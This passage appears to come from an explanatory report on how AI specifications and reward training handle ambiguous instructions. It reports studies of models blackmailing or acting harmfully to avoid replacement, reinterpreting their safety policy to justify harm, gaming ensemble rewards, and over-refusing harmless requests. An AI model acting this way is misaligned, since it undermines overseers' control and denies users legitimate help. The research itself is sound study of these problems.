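| minimize long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity | 0.016 |
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery, cruelty... | 0.265 | not promote or condone torture, slavery, cruelty... | 0.027 |
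| respect everyone's privacy, independence, reputation... | 0.345 | not infringe upon anyone's privacy, independence, reputation... | 0.096 |
| respect the right to freedom of thought, conscience... | 0.317 | not contain any content that violates that right | 0.051 |

The average entropy over the five rules fell from 0.34 to 0.04 after revision. The interpreters were a single model using each of the twelve methods in turn. For the first rule, the original entropy is what would result if one of the twelve interpreters disagreed with the rest in every conversation, and the revised entropy is what would result if one disagreed in about 8% of conversations.

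The two experiments used different rules and different panels, so their results can't show whether rewriting works better than prescribing a method. The results also don't show that five separate models would agree on the new wording, because the researchers chose it to suit one model.

Three of the revisions also change what the rule requires. A rule to "discourage and oppose" torture requires speaking against it, while a rule to "not promote or condone" torture only prohibits supporting it. A neutral account of the slave trade might break the first version and satisfy the second. Seven people compared the revised rules with the originals, and for each rule in the table most saw no substantial change in meaning. He and colleagues acknowledge that such shifts can occur, although their discussion gives the two versions of the torture rule in reverse order.

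### Contradictions and gaps in a full specification

A real specification contains many principles, which can conflict even when each is clear. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, looked for such conflicts by generating requests that force a choice between two values. They drew random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Many of the requests push the model hard towards one of the two values. In one, a user who is about to address the board asks for a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs.

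Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered more than 300,000 of these requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each of the two values. The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores, using whichever value divided the models more. They counted 1.5 or more as high, the level reached when half of the models' answers score 5 and the other half score 2. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

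The researchers then checked answers from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec, the only detailed public specification available to them. Three judge models read the whole document and decided by majority vote whether each answer complied. In the table, an answer "fails" if the judges found a violation or couldn't tell.

| 1,000 requests drawn from... | All five models pass | All five fail |
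|---|---|---|
| all the requests | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| those with high disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| those with high disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

OpenAI's models all broke the specification about five times as often when they disagreed. They all broke it on 9.7% of the requests where they disagreed most and 0.7% of those where they disagreed least, a ratio of more than 13. If five quite different answers all break the specification, there may be no answer that satisfies it.

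But at least one of the five models passed about 90% of the time, even on the requests with the most disagreement, so most disagreements don't mean that the demands were impossible to meet. The researchers also designed the requests to cause conflicts, so these percentages don't estimate how often the specification fails in ordinary use.

Zhang and colleagues examined individual cases and found several kinds of defect, including contradiction. The Model Spec told models to assume that users have good intentions and also to avoid helping with harm. When a risky request might be legitimate research and the list of restricted content didn't cover it, a model broke one of these principles whether it helped or refused.

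Elsewhere the specification had too little detail. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defence, all of OpenAI's models refused to explain how to make a firearm from household items. Some also suggested legal ways to stay safe. The judges passed all the answers because the specification didn't rank one kind of refusal above the other. OpenAI's safe-completion training, however, does reward the more helpful kind.

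Other disputes came from the wording of the rules. A parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that leaving out well-established theories broke the requirement to be factually accurate. o3 found no violation because the curriculum contained nothing false. In another case, o3 objected that an educational example of how banks assess loans carried no disclaimer about financial advice, while Claude Sonnet 4 accepted the answer.

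Each pair of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of answers. This is close to the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's raters, although the tasks were very different and these requests were unusually hard. A long specification and capable models as judges were not enough to settle hard cases.

### Agreement on a bad reading

The measure used by He and colleagues gives its best score to any unanimous verdict. If a revised rule led all twelve interpreters to fail every harmless answer, its entropy would be 0, just as if they had all judged correctly. The researchers acknowledge that more consistent judgements need not match what the rule's author intended. To test whether they match, the author would have to decide a set of cases in advance and compare the interpreters' verdicts with those decisions.

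Zhang and colleagues found that all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The refusals conflicted with the Model Spec, which required models to present views from any part of the spectrum of opinion and included an example in which the model writes a business plan for a tobacco company without moral objections. A developer may well prefer the refusal, since the essay's thesis is false, but then the specification needs an exception. Testing only for disagreement between models would have missed the problem, because they all refused.

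If "avoid harm" becomes "never state a dangerous dose" in the medication question from earlier sections, everyone will apply the rule in the same way. But the new rule reflects the view of the 60% of raters who wanted to prevent misuse, and a nurse with a routine question gets no answer. Clearer wording makes the choice between the raters' views visible but doesn't remove the need to choose.

### Rules and standards

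Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit, from standards, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. "Never state a dangerous dose" is a rule, while "Answer as a careful pharmacist would" is a standard because applying it takes judgement about the particular case.

Rules make behaviour easier to predict and check, and they are quick to update. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* names three situations in which clear rules make most sense: when mistakes would be very costly, when the model's own judgement may not be reliable enough, and when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage people to manipulate it. The third applies particularly to chatbots, because a user who knows that a good enough argument could persuade the model to give dangerous instructions has a reason to keep inventing arguments.

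Standards can cover cases that nobody foresaw. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who argued that it is hard to regulate the future because lawmakers don't know what facts will arise and haven't fully settled what they want. A longer rulebook helps only with the cases its writers can imagine. Whoever wrote the rule about dangerous doses, for example, might not have thought of a parent whose child has just swallowed some tablets.

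Whether a rule or a standard works better depends partly on how often unforeseen cases occur. Suppose a rule gives the right result in 98% of foreseen cases and 50% of unforeseen ones, while a standard gives the right result in 90% of both. The rule then does better overall if fewer than about 17% of cases are unforeseen. These figures are invented, and the comparison weights every mistake equally, though some mistakes do far more harm than others.

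*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) found uses for both broad and detailed principles. The researchers trained chatbots with a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest models learned to be generally harmless and to express no desire for power, although the principle mentioned neither. More detailed principles gave better control over particular kinds of harm. In He and colleagues' study, models often disagreed about similarly broad rules, so a principle can apparently be useful in training even when judges can't agree on how it applies to each answer. A reward model trained on many such judgements may learn what most of them have in common.

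Worked examples fall between rules and standards. According to Caputo, judges clarify a rule by applying it to varied cases and giving reasons, which guide later judges. A specification can include decided cases for the same purpose. Razeghi similarly recommends recording why one principle overrode another, so that others can review the decision.

Standards are harder to test. Asking a model which of two prepared answers is better doesn't show how often it would have asked a clarifying question instead. Razeghi argues that developers should examine the answers a model writes itself, because those show how it chooses to apply a principle.

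### Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents of 2026

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 relies mainly on Claude's judgement. It replaced a list of principles, the kind that He and colleagues had tested, with a long explanation of what Anthropic wants from Claude and why. Anthropic compares Claude to an experienced senior professional, whom an employer trusts to use judgement instead of following a rigid checklist. In announcing the constitution, Anthropic acknowledged that specific rules can make a model more predictable and easier to test. The constitution keeps a few "hard constraints" for high-stakes behaviour that Claude should never engage in, and Anthropic tries to explain those too.

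The legal scholar Yuval Shany finds that many parts of the constitution offer broad principles instead of clear-cut rules, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. But Shany also points to definitions, examples of decisions, a ranking of priorities and a distinction between strong and weak duties, all of which narrow the range of possible readings.

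OpenAI moved some way in the same direction on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions don't address the situation. The new version groups its guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version also drops most of the detailed guidance on style and explains more fully which instructions take priority when they conflict.

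OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) described a small set of hard rules that nobody can override and a larger set of defaults that developers and users can change. The October revision left the specification's red lines unchanged, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026).

The revised specification also warns against two opposite mistakes in reading a request. A model that follows instructions only literally, or seeks immediate approval, will fail in cases the user didn't anticipate. But a model that privately decides what the user "really" wants replaces the user's judgement with its own. If someone asks for help with an angry email, the model can mention that they may regret sending it, but it shouldn't act as if they had already decided not to send it.

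One remaining default concerns objectivity, one of the ideas that OpenAI's models had interpreted differently in the stress test. The new text lets users explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one merely because it thinks the user would like to hear it. This answers one question about what "objective" means and also discourages sycophancy.

Mowshowitz still regards the Model Spec as a set of rules for action, whereas Claude's constitution emphasises character, and he thinks the revision may have widened this difference. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show a reader or a model what to do when the values conflict. This is a serious weakness if the examples are supposed to work like legal precedents. Publishing a specification also doesn't guarantee that models will follow it, and OpenAI acknowledges that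 its models do not yet fully do so.

### Does teaching the reasons work better?

Until recently, developers had mostly argued about rules and judgement on philosophical grounds. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) studied the question experimentally. They trained pretrained models on synthetic documents that discuss a specification, then fine-tuned them on examples of the behaviour that specification calls for.

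A toy experiment shows why this extra stage could matter. Two copies of Llama 3.1 8B were trained on identical conversations in which the assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. One copy had first been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. The first copy then preferred cheaper art, transport and clothing, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The cheese conversations fit both explanations, and the documents determined which one each copy applied to other topics.

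Li and colleagues then tested safety on agent tasks like those described earlier, in which a model can do something harmful to avoid being replaced. The models were fine-tuned only on simple, single-reply conversations. Training on text about the specification before fine-tuning reduced misaligned behaviour from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. A method based on the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment, in which the examples include reasoning about the policy, reduced it only to 48% and 14%.

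This comparison shows the value of teaching the specification's content, but that content included both guidance and reasons. To separate their effects, the researchers wrote three specifications around the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second also explained the values behind each rule, and the third divided each rule into many subrules. The second and third were equally long, and the model for each specification received the same amount of training data.

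Both additions reduced misaligned behaviour compared with the rules alone. They differed most clearly in policy misuse, the researchers' term for a model reinterpreting its own safety policy to justify a harmful action. The table shows how often this occurred.

| Model | Rules only | Rules with subrules | Rules with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 20% | 12% | 2% |
| Qwen3 | 6% | 2% | 0% |

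Adding reasons to the rules prevented this better than adding the same length of detail. A model trained only on the text of a rule can interpret it to permit what the model was going to do anyway, which is harder if the training also covers the rule's purpose. However, the evidence comes from two fairly small models and one family of scenarios. The advantage of training on the documents first may also shrink as fine-tuning increases. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 on up to 80,000 examples that included reasoning, it did about as well without the document training, though by then the test had become too easy to separate the two methods.

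Anthropic found a similar pattern in Claude. As described earlier, examples in which the assistant explained its values reduced misalignment much more than examples of good behaviour alone. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on conversations in which the user, not the AI, faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice. About 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced misaligned behaviour in the agent tests to roughly 1%. Matching that result with scenarios resembling the tests took about 28 times as much data. Training on the advice conversations also improved the model's conduct in a broader assessment, so it is less likely that the model had only learned to pass the agent tests.

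The quality of the advice was crucial. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution, and without this step the misalignment rate was 19%. The rewriting could have improved both the recommendations and the reasons given for them, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the reasons.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AI systems that behave well. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The model learned the constitution's content better from documents than from chats containing the same information. The improvements in alignment persisted through later reinforcement learning, so teaching a model the constitution can complement training it on rewards.

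*Beyond Preferences* (2026) built a constitution from the public's own reasons and values and compared it with one from an earlier method, ICAI. Survey participants overwhelmingly preferred the new constitution. Models trained on the two scored about the same on benchmarks, although answers from the model trained on the new constitution put more emphasis on ethics, safety and non-discrimination. People's approval of a constitution is therefore weak evidence that it will make a model measurably safer.

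Developers could train a model to interpret whatever specification it receives, instead of teaching it one specification thoroughly. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) pairs each training prompt with a randomly chosen set of principles. The model drafts an answer, criticises it against each principle and revises it, so that it learns a procedure it can apply to principles it hasn't seen. A developer could then change the specification without retraining the model. The written criticism would also help developers find ambiguous wording, since they could see, for example, that the model had taken "avoid harm" to mean refusing the nurse's question.

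## Can training allow for doubt about what the raters meant?

When developers can't make an instruction precise, they can design training to account for its ambiguity. They can have the reward model predict how widely raters differ, ask raters about helpfulness and harm separately, or treat the whole reward as imperfect evidence of what people want. Developers have used separate scores for helpfulness and safety to train released models such as Llama 2 and GPT-5. Researchers have tested most of the other methods only on small models or in simulations.

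### Predicting a range of scores

In the medication example, refusal won because the reward model gave each answer a single score, which hid the two readings of "avoid harm". Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer. In one version it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers A to B is

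Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If raters judge an answer by different standards, σ should be large, and collecting more data won't shrink it. A categorical version assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores, so it can represent two opposed camps.

Training can then reward a low quantile of the range instead of the average. An answer's score falls below the 1% quantile only 1% of the time. In the normal version, this quantile is μ − 2.33σ. The table applies it to the values in the medication example.

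| Answer | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average | 1% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| General guidance | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Full detail | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |

General guidance wins because it is the only answer that both groups accept. It also wins at any other quantile below 40%. Above 40%, refusal's quantile jumps to 1 and refusal wins again.

But the table uses the raters' true values, while the reward model learns only from their votes. The categorical version can fit those votes exactly in at least two ways. In the first, guidance always scores 0.5, refusal has a 60% chance of scoring 1 and otherwise scores 0, and full detail has a 40% chance of scoring 1 and otherwise scores 0. In the second, refusal always scores 0.5, guidance has a 60% chance of scoring 0.4 and otherwise scores 0.6, and full detail scores as before. The 1% quantile is highest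 for guidance under the first fit and for refusal under the second. Votes on these three answers can't show which fit is right, though comparisons with other answers might.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's hh-rlhf, using the same mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels as in their earlier jailbreak test.

| Reward model | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
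|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal version, average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal version, 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical version, average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical version, 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both versions did worse than the ordinary model when they only predicted a range. They did better than it once the researchers used the low quantile, and the categorical version nearly halved the ordinary model's failure rate.

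Developers can also use the predicted ranges to spot when raters are applying different standards. In the normal version, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the mixture. A developer who saw such a drop could look for an ambiguous instruction before training a policy.

The method needs no new labels and only a small change to the reward model. However, Siththaranjan and colleagues tested only reward models. A policy under strong optimisation pressure might find bad answers for which the reward model wrongly predicts a narrow range of high scores.

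### Does caution bring over-refusal back?

Optimising for the most critical raters could easily teach a model to refuse, depending on how those raters score refusals. In the medication example, 40% of the raters consider a refusal worthless, so a refusal scores poorly at the low quantile.

The objection is stronger when raters agree that refusing is mediocre. Suppose everyone scores the refusal of a harmless request at 0.3. A full answer scores 1 with 95% of raters and 0 with the other 5%, who misread the instructions. The full answer averages 0.95, but its 1% quantile is 0, so the refusal ranks higher by that measure. At the 10% quantile, the full answer scores 1 and ranks higher. The choice of quantile therefore determines how small a minority can block an answer. A developer who raises the quantile to ignore careless raters will also ignore a minority of the same size with a real objection.

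In the first dataset that Mu and colleagues collected, few refusals were marked as bad. A reward model trained on it would probably predict consistently good scores for refusals, so using a low quantile of those scores as the reward would increase over-refusal. The method needs examples of bad refusals as much as ordinary RLHF does.

The jailbreak experiment doesn't settle the question. The low-quantile models were about two percentage points less accurate on helpfulness than the ordinary one, but accuracy here measures how well they choose between two given answers, not how often a policy trained on them would refuse.

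### Asking about helpfulness and harm separately

Raters sometimes disagree because one question makes them weigh two things at once. For the models described in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta asked raters about helpfulness and safety separately, with different guidelines for each, and collected over a million comparisons. It then trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety.

On pairs compared for helpfulness, the helpfulness model picked the preferred answer 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. On pairs compared for safety, the safety model picked the preferred answer only slightly more often than the helpfulness model, 64.5% of the time against 62.8%. The helpfulness model's training data included some safety comparisons, which may explain why it did almost as well on these pairs.

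Meta used the safety score if a prompt was tagged as likely to produce unsafe answers or if the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. At that threshold, 89% of the answers the safety model flagged were unsafe, but it flagged only 55% of all unsafe answers.

Under this rule, a model that needlessly refuses a harmless but tagged request loses no reward for being unhelpful. That may have contributed to Llama 2's high refusal rate on XSTest. Lambert recalls that complaints about "too much RLHF" were most prominent around the release of the Llama 2 chat models, and attributes the balance between safety and other abilities to the developers' training methods and data guidelines.

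Meta also left out every pair in which the rater had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it believed that people would prefer safer answers. Some of those choices were probably mistakes. Others may have come from raters who thought the safe answer was uselessly cautious, in which case leaving them out removed that view from the reward model's training data.

Separate scores are the best-tested of these ideas at the scale of deployed models. Yuan and colleagues used them in GPT-5's safe-completion training. Han and colleagues used them when testing heart reactions on real users, and gave each reward its own set of prompts. Raising the weight on hearts still lowered the other two scores, so separating the rewards lets a developer adjust the trade-off but doesn't remove it.

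### Setting a limit on harm

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) maximised helpfulness within a limit on expected harm. Their raters first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, then ranked the answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Raters agreed more often on helpfulness (69.0%) and safety (66.5%) than when they gave a single overall preference (61.7%), but they still differed on about a third of safety judgements.

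The rankings for helpfulness trained a reward model R. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a cost model C, which should give harmful answers a positive score and safe ones a negative score. The policy's objective is to

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

where d sets how far below zero the average cost must be. Training handles the limit by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

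E[R(x, y)] − λ · (E[C(x, y)] + d)

The multiplier λ changes during training according to

new λ = λ · exp(α · λ · (E[C(x, y)] + d))

where α controls how quickly it adjusts. With λ = 1 and α = 0.04, an average cost 2 points above the limit raises λ to 1.08, and one 2 points below lowers it to 0.92. Safety thus gains weight while the model breaks the limit and loses weight once it complies. This should discourage over-refusal, because a model already within the limit has little to gain from being even more cautious.

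Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, a small model, and its rate of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53% to 2.5%. People also found the final model more helpful, and its gains in Elo rating correspond to beating the original about 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. The researchers also tried seven fixed weights in place of the adjustable λ, but none balanced the two goals as well in GPT-4's evaluations.

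The limit applies only to the average. If 90% of answers have a cost of −1 and 10% have a cost of 9, the average is 0 and the model meets a limit of zero. Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to satisfy the limit, but found this too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee that the trained model meets its constraint. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and makes the trade-off while the model writes its answer. Both methods still depend on a learned measure of harm.

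That measure may be unreliable. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, found that the original cost model reacted to alarming words. For example, it rated as unsafe an answer that told a novelist to have the character call a locksmith. It passed only 94 of 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF model, although people confirmed that at least 714 were safe. If a cost model flags so many harmless answers, the measured cost stays above the limit, λ keeps rising, and training pushes the policy away from those answers.

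Pandit and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and Dai and colleagues had measured 85–96% accuracy on their own test data. The gap between the two groups' results is so large that they may have used different rules to convert scores into verdicts. Pandit and colleagues also blame the ranking data, arguing that comparisons outnumber safety labels and can cause the less safe of two harmless answers to be classed as harmful. But Dai and colleagues' published loss includes both answers' safety labels in every comparison, so the labels should not be outnumbered.

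Pandit and colleagues propose instead labelling any answer that could help a malicious user as unsafe, whatever the user's intent. This makes labels more consistent, but it would class a full answer to the nurse's question as unsafe. By contrast, the scoring guidance in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to images, gives a bare refusal 0 for harmlessness and only a well-reasoned explanation 2 or 3. This discourages needless refusals, but it also brings helpfulness back into a question meant to be only about harm.

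### Combining several reward models

Reward models trained on the same comparisons can score a new answer differently. Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether the differences within an ensemble of five could be used to catch mistakes. Suppose four models give an answer 3 points and the fifth gives it −2, while all five give a second answer 1 point. The first answer has the higher average, 2 against 1. If the developer subtracts the standard deviation from the average, the first answer drops to 0 and the second, still at 1, ranks higher.

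The researchers added a small penalty that kept the sum of the two scores in each training pair close to zero, so that the members' scores would be on a common scale.

One study compared ensembles of separately pretrained reward models with ensembles whose members shared pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning. When summaries were selected from 64 candidates, a larger reward model scored the selected summary higher than the starting model's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared pretraining and 90% with a separately pretrained ensemble. Subtracting the standard deviation of the members' scores from their average made little difference, so most of the benefit came from having varied members.

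The ensembles still failed when every member made the same mistake. About 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the helpfulness data were lists, yet reinforcement learning against the ensemble raised the share to roughly 50%. Summaries doubled in length. When the researchers rewarded factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushed the policy far from the original data, to outputs on which all the members extrapolated in the same wrong way.

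A simple formula shows the limit. If members share an error with variance s and each adds an independent error with variance v, the variance of the average error over k members is

s + v/k

With s and v both equal to 1, five members reduce the variance from 2 to 1.2, but adding more members cannot reduce it below 1. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that disagreement between members gives no information about the error they share.

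This makes ensembles a poor remedy for ambiguous instructions, though they are better suited to errors caused by limited data. In the medication example, every member would learn from the same votes that refusal deserves the highest reward, so the members would agree. A developer who had recorded which rater made each choice could instead train one member on each group's votes. General guidance would then rank second for both members, while refusal would rank last for one and full detail would rank last for the other.

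Separately pretraining five reward models takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that need less compute because their members share most of one model and differ only in their final layers or in small sets of added weights. But members that share a pretrained model are also more likely to share its errors. The reward models used by Eisenstein and colleagues had at most 3 billion parameters, so their results are not evidence about ensembles at the scale of current systems.

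### Teaching a model how people disagree

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHALA-LLM*, trained a model to predict how people's labels would be divided. Their main task asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using a dataset in which 100 people labelled each example. The model writes down a probability for each label and receives the reward

H · (1 − D)

D measures the distance between the predicted and actual splits, from 0 for a perfect match to 1. H measures how divided the labels were, from 0 if everyone agreed to 1 if they split evenly among all the options. H is meant to give disputed examples more influence.

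The new model's average distance on this task was 0.18, compared with 0.48 for a model trained to predict the majority label and 0.38 for the untrained model. So training on majorities made the model worse at representing disagreement. The new model also predicted the most common label more accurately (76.8% against 69.9%). Its advantage was smaller on emotion recognition, where the distance fell only from 0.58 to 0.54 in one dataset of emotional speech.

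It is doubtful that H helps. The training algorithm divides each reward by the spread of rewards for the same example, which should cancel most of the effect of multiplying them all by H. Without H, the distance on the main task was 0.19, almost as good as with it, and the distance on a second emotion dataset was slightly better.

A developer could learn from a model like this that raters would probably split 60 to 40 over refusing the medication question, but not which answer to give. The method also needs many labels per example, while most of InstructGPT's comparisons had only one. Wu and colleagues tested a single 7-billion-parameter model on tasks with fixed labels, and they acknowledge that their experiments don't cover open-ended answers.

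### Treating the reward as evidence

The methods above change how training represents the raters' judgements. A more radical approach treats the developer's whole reward as a clue to what the developer wanted. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes that people write rewards with particular situations in mind, so a reward is good evidence about those situations and weaker evidence about others. By Bayes' rule,

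P(intended reward | stated reward) ∝ P(stated reward | intended reward) · P(intended reward)

The first factor on the right is high if behavior that follows the stated reward would also score well on the intended reward in the situations the designer considered. In the paper's example, a designer teaches a robot to reach a target while preferring dirt paths to grass. The designer never thinks about lava, so the stated reward is no evidence that lava is safe. If the robot considers all the plausible intended rewards and plans cautiously, it goes around the lava.

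Labelling instructions could be treated the same way. Suppose the developers wrote "avoid harm" while thinking about bomb-making. They would have wanted the model to refuse such requests whether their aim was to prevent misuse or to keep users safe and informed. The instruction is equally likely under either aim, so it can't help the model decide between them when a nurse asks about a dose. The calculation makes this doubt explicit, but the model would need other evidence to resolve it.

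In an assistance game, a person knows the goal and the system doesn't, but both are rewarded according to that goal. The system therefore benefits from learning about the goal by observing the person, asking questions or waiting for approval. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) analyses a simple case in which a system can act, do nothing or let a person decide. If the action's value to the person is U, acting is worth E[U] on average and doing nothing is worth 0. If the person knows U, letting them decide is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than either.

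For example, if an action has a 70% chance of being worth 1 and a 30% chance of being worth −2, acting immediately is worth 0.1 on average. Deferring to a person who blocks the bad cases is worth 0.7. But if the person approves half of all actions at random, deferring is worth only 0.05, so acting is better. Once the system is certain about U, deferring also has no benefit by its own estimate, even if that estimate is wrong. More votes from raters who share a misreading could produce this false certainty.

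Inverse reward design and assistance games handle the widest range of unclear instructions, including ones that leave out situations nobody considered, but they are also the hardest to apply. Inverse reward design has to work out what behaviour many possible rewards would produce. "Inverse Reward Design" tests the method in small simulated worlds. An assistance game needs a realistic model of how people act on their goals. If that model assumes all raters read the instructions the same way, the system will draw wrong conclusions from their choices.

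*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) showed that assistance games can work on a larger problem. The researchers trained an assistant that helped people build houses in the video game Minecraft. The assistant wasn't told the design, but people needed fewer actions to finish with its help. The range of goals a chatbot's users might have is much less clearly defined, and nobody seems to have published a test of using a full assistance game to train a deployed language model.
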